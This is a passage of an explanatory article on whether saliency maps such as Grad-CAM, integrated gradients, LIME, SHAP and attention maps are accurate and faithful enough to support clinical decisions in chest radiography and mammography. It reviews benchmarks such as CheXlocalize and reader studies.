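# When saliency maps are sufficient for clinical decisions in radiology and dermatology

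## What a saliency map is and how it is computed

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that assigns each region a number for how much it contributed to an AI model's output. Software usually draws the numbers as colors, red for high and blue for low, so the overlay is also called a heatmap. Neural networks that analyze radiographs or skin photographs return only a score for each diagnosis, and saliency maps are an attempt to explain those scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practicing radiologists, calls saliency maps the most widely used explanation method in radiology.

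When a model flags a chest radiograph for a lung nodule, a saliency map might show a red patch over the right upper lung. A radiologist might use the patch to find the nodule, which could be a centimeter across and half hidden behind a rib. She might also use it to judge whether the flag is right, and dismiss the flag if the patch is on the shoulder instead. Or she might want to know why the model flagged the image, since a model that reacts to something other than nodules will make mistakes on other images too.

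These uses have different requirements. To find the nodule, she needs a patch over it, and how the network arrived at its score hardly matters. To judge the flag, she needs patches on false flags to look different from patches on true ones. This is much harder, because a false flag can come with a neat patch over a spot where two ribs cross. To learn why the model raised the flag, she needs a patch that reflects the model's calculation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a related distinction between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once a hospital installs it.

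A map is *sufficient* for a stated decision if the map and image together let the reader act, and if a specific error becomes rarer than it would be with the model's score alone. For the nodule, the decision might be whether to order a CT scan, and the error might be a scan for a nodule that does not exist. We compare against the score because the model provides it anyway. The error must be specified because a map that helps a reader find a nodule she would have missed on one film can lead her to report one that is not there on the next. The second mistake is an example of over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without an aid, provide evidence on whether a map is sufficient.

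A saliency map is *plausible* if it highlights what an expert would expect, whether or not the model used it, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model's output depended on. The radiologists' review gives the example of models for pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) that rely on the chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The drain is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. If such a model's map highlighted the drain, it would be faithful but implausible. A plausible but unfaithful map, which highlighted the collapsed lung when the model had relied on the drain, would be more worrying because nobody could detect the problem by looking at it.

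### Scores, flags and boxes

The model in this example is a classifier. It gives the whole image a score for each finding, and it was not trained to mark where the finding is. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe a typical arrangement. For each finding, their network computes a number $z$, which can be any positive or negative number, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They set a threshold for each finding using images held back from training, and the model flags the finding if the score exceeds the threshold. The model's confidence is the distance between the score and the threshold.

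A score of 0.88 does not necessarily mean an 88% chance of a nodule. Chapagai and colleagues weighted positive training examples up to eight times as heavily as negative ones because positives were rarer, and such weighting tends to raise scores. At the three sites where they tested two networks, between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, so a reader has good reason to want help judging them.

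A saliency map is computed from a classifier that has already been trained. Developers train a detector, by contrast, to output boxes around lesions, using images in which experts have marked them. If the detector puts a box in the wrong place during training, its parameters are adjusted to reduce the error. A classifier's training doesn't correct its saliency map in this way. Results for one method therefore aren't evidence about the other, so a trial in which radiologists found more nodules with a detector's boxes doesn't show that saliency maps help.

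A viewer cannot always tell whether a box on the screen was drawn from a saliency map or by a network trained on marked boxes. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) kept the regions where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On photographs of animals and household objects, with several guesses allowed per image, this gave a localization error of 42.9%, compared with 26.7% for a network of the same basic design trained on marked boxes. Those figures are more than a decade old and do not come from medical images, so the size of the gap will not carry over to radiographs. A buyer who sees a box around a nodule should still ask how it was produced.

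### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the methods that radiologists meet most often. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grids in later layers are coarser and respond to more complex patterns. In Chapagai and colleagues' network, a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 by 10. Each square of the grid, called a map cell, covers 32 by 32 pixels, which limits how small a finding the map can locate.

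Call the channels of the last convolutional layer $A_k$, with height $H$ and width $W$. Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of the score $z$ with respect to each channel at each cell, that is, how much $z$ would change if the value there rose slightly. Averaging over the cells gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

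$$L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the radiograph by interpolation, which gives the patch its smooth edges. The procedure requires one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it takes very little computation.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because cells with negative totals probably belong to some other category in the picture. When they left the values in, localization error on their photographs rose from about 60% to 75%. On a radiograph, however, removing them hides the cells where the activations lowered the nodule score from the reader.

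Suppose the grid is 2 by 2 with two channels, and the network computes the score by averaging each channel over the four cells, multiplying the averages by weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, and adding the results to a constant $b = -1$, called the bias. Raising channel 1 by one unit in any one cell raises its average by a quarter and the score by half a unit, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. By the same reasoning, $\alpha_2 = -0.25$.

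| Cell | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $0.5A_1 - 0.25A_2$ | Negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 6 | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

The channel averages are 2 and 1, so the score is $z = 2\cdot2 - 1\cdot1 - 1 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model flags a nodule. The patch appears in the upper left.

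The fourth column sums to 3, which is exactly $z - b$. This is no accident of the numbers. Many common classifiers, among them the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues used, end the way the toy network does, with average pooling and a linear layer:

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

Now swap the order of the two sums and write $M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$. This grid $M$ is the class activation map that Zhou and colleagues had introduced before Grad-CAM existed, and the equation becomes

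$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v) = HW\,(z-b)$$

In the example, $M$ has the values 11, 2, −1 and 0, which add up to 12, or four times 3. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map is $M$ divided by $HW$, because the gradient equals $w_k/HW$ at every cell. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this numerically on eight radiographs, where the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015 against a peak value of about 31.

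The full map therefore shows how the score, minus a constant, is distributed over the image. It also shows location, which the score lacks because averaging discards it. If the upper-left and lower-right cells swapped contents, the score would stay at 2 but the patch would move to the opposite corner. The map is not an independent check on the score, because both are computed from the same activations and weights. A reader who treats the patch as additional evidence for the flag is counting the same evidence twice. For example, if the filters respond to a nipple shadow just as they would to a nodule, the resulting activations both raise the score and color the patch.

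The display usually doesn't even show how much evidence there is. If the software rescales each map to fill the color scale, the strongest cell is red whether its value was 2.75 or 0.03, so a barely positive finding looks as vivid as an obvious one.

The identity is exact only when the network ends this way. If more nonlinear layers follow the last feature map, the Grad-CAM weights only approximate how the score depends on each channel, and the sum no longer equals the score. The map is still computed from the activations that produced the score.

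### Other ways to compute a map

**Integrated gradients** works on pixels, so the map has no coarse grid. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a defect of plain gradients: if the score has already leveled off, a small change to a pixel does nothing, and a pixel that mattered a great deal gets a value of zero. Their remedy is to begin with a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, fade in the real image $x$ in small steps, and accumulate the gradients along the way:

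$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ indexes the pixels. The map's values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% of that difference, so each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. On a retinal photograph from a patient with diabetic eye disease, the map highlighted a few lesions, with positive values around the rim of each lesion and negative values inside it.

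The method's weak point in radiology is the baseline, and changing it changes the map. A black baseline can represent the absence of content in a photograph, but air also appears black on a conventional chest radiograph. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for a pixel that is already black, so the air of a pneumothorax can get almost no attribution however much the model relied on it.

**Occlusion** measures how far the model's score falls when part of the image is covered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the ball beside the dog still in view, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior,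 only one run per position, or 256 runs for a 16 by 16 grid. The result depends on the size of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that a score may also drop simply because the training data contained no such altered images, and a uniform grey block over a lung can resemble disease. If either of two nodules is enough to keep the score high, covering one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant.

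**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It greys out random subsets of them and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels were left visible, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The map colors each superpixel by its coefficient in this formula. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies as common default settings. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image. Computers are faster now, but a thousand runs per image is still a lot for a clinician with many images to read.

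LIME assumes that the score is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the patches, at least near the image in question, and that patches are the right units. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a counterexample to the second assumption. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. Dividing a medical image into patches, or superpixels, also causes problems. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which tried LIME on skin lesions among other images, found that it favors sharp boundaries and that noise can change how the superpixels form, and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. An ill-defined lung opacity has no sharp boundary for the superpixels to follow. *LIMEcraft* proposed letting a person draw the superpixels by hand.

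**SHAP** takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are the $M$ regions or pixels of the image. The method asks how much the output changes when region $i$ joins a set $S$ of regions already present, and averages the answer over all possible sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive division to meet three conditions: the shares account for the whole output, an absent region gets nothing, and a region's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Computing the shares exactly means considering every subset of regions. Fifty superpixels have $2^{50}$ subsets, about a quadrillion, so in practice everyone approximates. The usual approximations treat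 the features as independent, and some also treat the model as linear, but neighboring pixels of a radiograph are far from independent. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other radiographs as the background and drew 100 samples per explanation, and still limited SHAP and LIME to at most 500 radiographs per site because of the computation required.

Two mathematically well-founded methods can assign different importance to the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole result to the input of 1, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two. Both attributions are defensible, because the methods measure different things when a function's output depends on how its inputs compare. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated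 gradients, their method, does not address interactions between inputs.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Many newer models are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The vision transformer of Chapagai and colleagues divides a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels into 400 patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, from which it computes the scores. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights, which the network calculates separately for each image.

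This network does not end in average pooling, so the identity between map and score does not hold. Grad-CAM has to be adapted, and Chapagai and colleagues did this by treating the 768 numbers in each patch token as channels. Their maps were close to uniform over the image and agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a transformer for breast MRI, and Grad-CAM was one of the two that did best in tests of faithfulness. The two studies used different models, images and measures, so it is still unclear how well Grad-CAM works on transformers in general.

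Developers often show the attention weights themselves as the map, since the network already computes them. The simplest version plots how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout refines this by combining the weights of all layers to approximate how information travels from the patches to the output. Poolpol and colleagues note that raw attention shows only part of that flow, and that rollout has no theoretical justification. An attention weight measures how much a patch contributes to a token, but not whether that contribution raises or lowers the score.

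Neither kind of attention map is specific to one finding. A classifier that scores one radiograph for nodule, effusion and cardiomegaly has a single set of attention weights, so the reader sees the same map for all three. Methods that multiply the attention weights by gradients of one finding's score, such as gradient attention rollout, can produce a different map for each finding.

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer in words. MedGemma, a medical model of this type, converts the image into 256 tokens on a 16 by 16 grid and places them before the words of the question. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes computing a map by averaging the attention weights over layers 10 to 20 and over the parallel attention units within each layer, enlarging the grid to the size of the image, and keeping the top tenth. Each of these steps is a design choice. The developer also has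 to choose which word to measure attention from, because the model writes its answer one piece at a time and each piece has its own weights. There may be no score for "nodule" unless the developer constructs one, for instance from how much higher the model scores "yes" than "no".

The results so far are discouraging. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) shows examples in which existing methods spread color over much of the film or put it in the wrong place, though the examples were selected for a paper that proposes a rival method. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, add prior information about anatomy and the wording of the finding to attention rollout, and report better agreement with experts' annotations than an earlier method achieved. This makes the maps more plausible, but anatomical information would be expected to shift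 a map toward the right place whether or not the model used that place.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) checked attention maps from several such models against occlusion. One of the models, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time. It hardly used the radiograph, but its attention weights still produced a map.

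## Resolution: how small a finding a map can locate

The smallest finding a Grad-CAM map can locate depends on the size of its cells on the film. An adult chest radiograph measures about 35 by 43 cm. If the software fits the whole film into a 320-pixel input, each cell of DenseNet-121's 10 by 10 map covers 35 by 43 mm, or about 1,500 mm². A round nodule 10 mm across covers 79 mm², about 5% of one cell.

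Many models take a smaller input of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a 7 by 7 grid. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) used maps of this size. The table gives the areas of a nodule and a larger mass in map cells.

| Input (pixels) | Grid | Size of a cell on the film | 10 mm nodule, in cells | 30 mm mass, in cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 7 × 7 | 50 × 61 mm | 0.03 | 0.23 |
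| 320 × 320 | 10 × 10 | 35 × 43 mm | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 11 × 13 mm | 0.53 | 4.8 |

The nodule is about nine pixels wide and seven high in a 320-pixel input, so the network may still detect it, even though the map narrows its position down only to an area the size of a matchbox.

Mammograms cover a smaller area, but the findings are smaller too. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) cropped mammograms to the breast, padded them and resized them to 512 by 512 pixels for ResNet-50. This network's map cells are 32 pixels wide, like DenseNet-121's, so the map has 16 by 16 cells. If the padded image covers a square of 24 cm, each cell is 15 mm wide and each pixel about half a millimeter. A microcalcification, a speck of calcium that is often half a millimeter across or less, fills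 at most one pixel and less than a thousandth of a cell. Radiologists judge these specks partly by their shape, which a single pixel cannot show. A cluster of specks 10 mm across fills about a third of a cell, so at best the map could mark the cluster.

### Why the patch looks more precise than it is

Interpolation smooths over the cells, so the reader never sees them. In the common bilinear method, each pixel between four cell centers gets a weighted average of their values. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the strongest point of the enlarged map is always at a cell center. On a 10 by 10 grid, it can be in only 100 places.

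Coarse resolution can lower the *hit rate*, a common measure of localization defined as the share of findings for which the map's strongest point falls inside the experts' outline. Suppose the map's strongest cell always contains the finding. If a nodule is in a corner of that cell, the strongest point can still be up to 28 mm away from it. For findings scattered at random, the strongest point would fall inside a 10 mm nodule only about 5% of the time, and inside a 30 mm mass 47% of the time.

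The size of the patch depends mostly on a display setting. On a map with one strong cell and zeros around it, coloring everything above half the maximum produces a patch with the area of a circle 34 mm across. Coloring only what is above 80% of the maximum shrinks the circle to 13 mm, and the patch looks much like the outline of a nodule. The map contains no more information, and the center of the patch hasn't moved. Qiu measured the same effect on real maps. When he drew boxes around everything above half of each class activation map's range, the typical box had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box. At three quarters of the range, the ratio was 1.45.

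A cell's value also depends on tissue outside the cell. A filter three pixels wide combines each pixel with its neighbors. A second such filter, applied to the output of the first, covers five pixels, and every time the network halves the grid, later filters reach twice as far across the image. By the last layer of DenseNet-121, one cell can depend on pixels almost anywhere in the radiograph, although nearby pixels usually affect it most. If the cell over a nodule is red, the network may have responded to the nodule or to the edge of a rib two centimeters lower.

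### Finer maps

The obvious remedy is a larger input. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a nodule fills half a cell. But the network must process ten times as many pixels as at 320 by 320, and developers usually have to retrain it, because its filters were adjusted to nodules nine pixels wide and the nodules are now 29 pixels wide. Software can instead compute Grad-CAM from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, but the filters there respond to simple patterns such as edges, and a chest radiograph has many edges unrelated to nodules.

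Patch-based models apply high resolution only to parts of the image. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) tested one such model in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*. It takes mammograms of 2,944 by 1,920 pixels, at which a half-millimeter speck is about six pixels wide. One network scans the whole image for suspicious areas. The model then cuts out three patches, a second network analyzes them in more detail, and the final score combines the two stages. The weakness of this design is the selection step, because the second network never analyzes a lesion outside all three patches.

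Integrated gradients avoids the grid, but neighboring pixels can get very different values, so its maps often look like scattered dots. A reader who wants a location has to smooth the dots into a patch, which loses much of the resolution. A finer grid doesn't necessarily improve localization either, since many maps are far less precise than their grid allows. The vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested has map cells a quarter the area of DenseNet-121's, yet its hit rate on findings from Stanford Hospital was 0.381, compared with 0.575 for DenseNet-121.

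### The CheXlocalize benchmark

In CheXlocalize, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, Saporta and colleagues measured how well saliency maps locate findings on chest radiographs. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on ten findings in radiographs from Stanford. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* described the study as the first to compare saliency maps with human experts across several findings on radiographs.

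Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their results show how closely experts match the reference. Radiologists disagree about where a hazy opacity ends, so it would be unfair to expect a map to match the reference perfectly.

Besides the hit rate, Saporta and colleagues used *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover together. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. They outlined the parts of each map above a cut-off value. They scored only cases in which both the reference and the map marked the finding, so findings that the model had missed did not lower the maps' scores.

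Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. These differences are relative, so a hit rate of 0.60 would be about 29% lower than one of 0.85.

The maps' accuracy varied widely between findings. It was worst for lung lesions, the category that includes nodules, where the IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and the hit rate 65.9% lower. The maps also located support devices, such as tubes and pacemaker leads, poorly, with a hit rate of only 0.355. The model itself detected these devices very well. Its AUROC was 0.969, which means it scored a random image with a device higher than a random image without one about 97% of the time. A tube a few millimeters wide passes through many map cells but fills little of any of them, so the map's strongest point can easily lie beside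 it. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that detects a finding accurately will also mark it in the right place.

The maps had a higher IoU than the radiologists for atelectasis (airless lung) and for consolidation, where the margin was 128.1%. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because a large, loose patch may overlap a generous reference better than a tight outline does. On the same images, Qiu found that the second group of radiologists drew outlines with a median of 68% of the area of the first group's. By hit rate, which doesn't favor large patches, the maps weren't significantly better than the radiologists for any finding.

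Saporta and colleagues then used regressions to test how IoU varied with the size and shape of a finding. The predicted IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest finding in the data than for the smallest, 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the least, and 0.256 lower for the least rectangular than for the most. Some of this follows from how IoU is calculated. If a map marks exactly one cell of the 10 by 10 grid and a 10 mm nodule lies wholly inside it, the IoU is 0.05. But the gap between the maps and the radiologists, whose outlines the team scored in the same way, was also wider for small, elongated and irregular findings, so the measure can't fully explain the results.

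The IoU was higher when the model was more confident, but the correlation across all findings was weak, at 0.285. Some of that correlation arose because the regressions included wrong predictions, for which there is no overlap. When only correctly detected findings were included, the hit rate rose with confidence for four of the ten findings.

Saliency maps are still less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. On the 520 CheXlocalize findings for which Chapagai and colleagues measured the hit rates of 0.575 and 0.381, the radiologists scored 0.888. The results again depended on the finding. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 0.964 on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, while its rate across all annotated findings at two Vietnamese hospitals was 0.327. The cardiomegaly result doesn't show that localization is solved, because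 the heart is in nearly the same place on every film.

### Comparing a map with a fixed guess

A localization score can't be interpreted without the score of a fixed guess. Pleural effusions, collections of fluid around the lung, usually settle at the bottom of the chest when the patient is upright. Suppose one point near the base of the right lung falls inside the outline of 60% of effusions. A program that colored that point on every film would have a hit rate of 0.6 without analyzing any image, and a saliency map with the same hit rate would be no better. Nodules can occur anywhere in the lungs, so the best fixed point might hit only 2% of them. A hit rate of 0.3 for nodules, though lower, would then be good evidence that the map depends on the image.

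Qiu applied this idea to 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on ChestX-ray14 images. He turned each map into a box and compared it with three control boxes of the same size: one shifted, one in a random place and one at the center of the image. For each finding, the map had to beat the best control. He counted a box as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient standard.

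Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was correct for 53% of boxes, averaged over eight findings. The best controls, which were boxes placed without regard to where the finding was on the film, were correct for 36%, about two thirds as many. Class activation maps scored 48%, against 37% for the controls. Qiu excluded cardiomegaly from his count because, under one overlap measure, a control box was correct every time. A map over the heart would not explain a diagnosis of cardiomegaly anyway, since the diagnosis depends on the heart's width relative to the chest. Across three networks and two overlap measures, the two methods reliably beat the controls for only two to four of the remaining seven findings.

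Grad-CAM's accuracy for nodules was only 13% under the second overlap measure, which divides the shared area by the area of the map's box. But the map and the best control disagreed in seven to ten nodule cases, depending on the training run, and the map was right every time. This comparison shows that Grad-CAM was responding to where the nodules were, but not often or precisely enough to rely on.

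Qiu tested whether radiologists could beat boxes this loose, using the radiologists from CheXlocalize. Their boxes beat shifted copies of themselves for four to seven of the seven or eight findings he could test, depending on which group of radiologists served as the reference and how he drew the boxes. On the same dataset, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% under the second overlap measure, slightly below the 60.6% of its best controls. Qiu's paper is a single-author preprint that also proposes a rival method, but these comparisons don't involve that method. If anything, his test is too strict, because the map must beat whichever of three controls turns out to score best.

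He also built a map from a network never trained on diagnoses. The map scored each patch of a radiograph by how unusual it was compared with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs. At the lenient standard it was correct for 50% of boxes, which placed it between class activation maps and Grad-CAM. A map can therefore mark abnormal areas about as well as the standard methods without showing why a classifier called the image abnormal.

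Parameswari Krishnamurthy and her colleagues at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made a similar comparison for vision-language models, in an audit accepted at MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing. According to The New Indian Express, they compared maps from four models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of public chest radiographs. Their baseline was an anatomical template, which colors the area where a disease occurs on average. The Russian technology article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) reports that the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases.

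MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did locate findings that were far from their usual place. A template does badly on these atypical cases by definition, so it is easier to beat there. But a model that only highlighted the usual place would also do badly, so the result suggests that these two models get at least some information about location from the image.

Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, suggested that the maps may look like templates because the models diagnose first and use the diagnosis to place the map. When the team removed the diagnostic information, localization got worse. A diagnosis of effusion is enough to predict fairly well where the color should go, since the fluid is usually at the lung bases. This prediction is of little use to a radiologist, who already checks there and needs help with less typical cases, such as an effusion trapped high between two lobes.

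Other tests of vision-language models have been less favorable. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes on 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. This was less than for shifted boxes (4.2%) or randomly placed boxes (4.8% and 5.2%). On the CheXlocalize outlines, none of their methods for vision-language models put more than 22% of the map's total value inside the outline. Two ordinary chest radiograph classifiers clearly beat shuffled maps in the same tests, so the radiographs were not the problem. It's hard to say how these results fit with MedGemma's success on atypical cases in Hyderabad, since the teams used different images and may have computed their maps differently.

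Small findings are difficult for these models as well. MedGemma's 16 by 16 grid divides a chest film into cells of 22 by 27 mm. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* acknowledges that even its own method needs sharper localization for small findings.

### Results on mammograms

Cancers on a mammogram can be much smaller than a pneumonia, and a screening radiologist has to find them among many harmless densities. Cerekci and colleagues had three breast radiologists draw boxes around pathology-confirmed cancers, then tested three saliency methods on 748 women, about half of whom had cancer. The scoring was generous, because a map's strongest point counted as a hit even if it was up to 15 pixels outside the box, or about 7 mm if the image covers 24 cm. Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.41, and two variants of the same approach, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM,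 had hit rates of 0.30 and 0.35. The differences were not statistically significant.

The model detected only 69% of the cancers, and the maps were hardly more accurate on those, with hit rates of 0.41, 0.31 and 0.36. Grad-CAM's strongest point fell outside the cancer in about six out of ten detected cases. On chest radiographs from Stanford, by contrast, Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's hit rate rose from 0.541 for all annotated findings to 0.687 for those that the model flagged.

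The small input probably explains part of the problem in mammography, but how much is unclear because the hit rates combine masses and microcalcifications. Even the hit rate of 0.41 is hard to interpret without comparing it with that of a guess that always marks the same location, because breast cancers are most common in the upper outer part of the breast.

Lewis and colleagues tested their high-resolution model on 30 cases chosen for their calcifications, including ten cancers. At a threshold of 0.2, the model detected 80% of the cancers, compared with 63% for 35 human readers. It correctly cleared 75% of the other cases, compared with 68% for the readers. The team chose the threshold using the same 30 cases, which makes the model look better than it would on new ones.

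In one cancer case, the map highlighted an area that overlapped the lesion even though the score was 0.087, far below the threshold. About 37% of the readers also missed this cancer, and they might have caught it if they had seen the map. But many systems show a map only when the model flags something, so they would not have shown this one. Showing maps for every negative case would also have a drawback, because every map has a strongest point, even on a normal mammogram. One case isn't enough to estimate how often the map marks a cancer when the score is low.

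### Looking again and measuring

Whether a coarse map is good enough depends on how the reader uses it. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own radiology model, argues that IoU is the wrong measure for attention maps because they can mark the right region without tracing the lesion's edge. The developer has an interest in a more lenient standard, but the argument is right for a reader who only wants to know where to look again.

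Suppose a map marks the right cell of a 10 by 10 grid, and the radiologist also searches the eight cells around it. She then searches 9% of the film for the nodule behind the rib, and any error due to the nodule's position within the cell no longer matters. On a 7 by 7 grid she would search 18%. The hit rate is too strict for this purpose because it counts a miss when the map's strongest point is just beside the nodule. A better measure would be the share of findings inside the highlighted area, reported with the size of that area and the share that a template of equal size would contain. The size is needed because a map that colored the whole film would contain every finding.

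In a reader study of 124 cases, the Hyderabad team showed maps to two radiologists. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the marked regions, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. According to The New Indian Express, the researchers say this is because radiologists also examine the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader map may be more useful. A broad patch covering a plausible region may also simply look right to them. The preference doesn't show that MedGemma's maps helped the radiologists find more disease.

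*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) gives an idea of how often maps meet the looser standard. Experts graded 116 maps from a model that sorts chest radiographs by urgency. They found 54.3% acceptable, meaning that the map was centered on the finding or covered it with little spillover. Another 26.7% failed completely, mostly because the highlighted patch was on a pacemaker lead or other hardware. A radiologist would recognize that error at once and lose only a few seconds, but she would get no help with the finding. Maps for pulmonary edema and pleural effusion got the best grades. These findings are large and often in predictable places, so a fixed template might have earned good grades too.

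If the map marks the right region in only half of cases, the radiologist can look there first but must still read the rest of the film. If she finds nothing in the marked region, the nodule could easily be somewhere else, so she can't yet dismiss the flag.

Measuring a finding requires far more precision than locating it. Recommendations for nodules found on CT change at diameters of 6 and 8 mm, so an error of 2 mm can change when a patient comes back for another scan. A map that outlines a circular 10 mm nodule with a 14 mm circle on the same center has an IoU of about 0.5, which many localization studies would count as a good match.

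At the usual cut-off of half the map's range, Qiu found that only 14% of boxes from class activation maps and 12% from Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.5. Higher cut-offs brought the boxes much closer to the right size, but the figures fell to 6% and 5% because smaller boxes in slightly wrong places overlap less. A radiologist sizing a nodule or aiming a biopsy needle needs her own measurement or a model trained on experts' outlines.

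## Testing whether a map reflects what the model used

A map can mark the right part of a radiograph without revealing anything about the model. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest radiographs. They computed maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Then they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and computed the maps again. The maps from the random network matched the boxes drawn around the pneumonia better than the maps from the trained network did.

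Many saliency methods highlight edges and bright areas regardless of what the network has learned, and a lung opacity often has both. The lungs also fill much of a chest X-ray, so a map that highlights them broadly will overlap with many areas of pneumonia. For both reasons, a map can look plausible even if it doesn't reflect what the model used.

A faithful map can also look wrong, like the map over the chest drain in the first section. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by researchers at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A map highlighting this text would fail a comparison with experts' outlines, even though it would correctly show what the classifier used. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their localization scores.

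Faithfulness needs its own tests. There is no record of what the network used, so testers cannot check the map directly. Instead, they change the weights, the image or the training run and check whether the map changes as it should.

### Randomizing the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the first layer, and recomputing the map after each step. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

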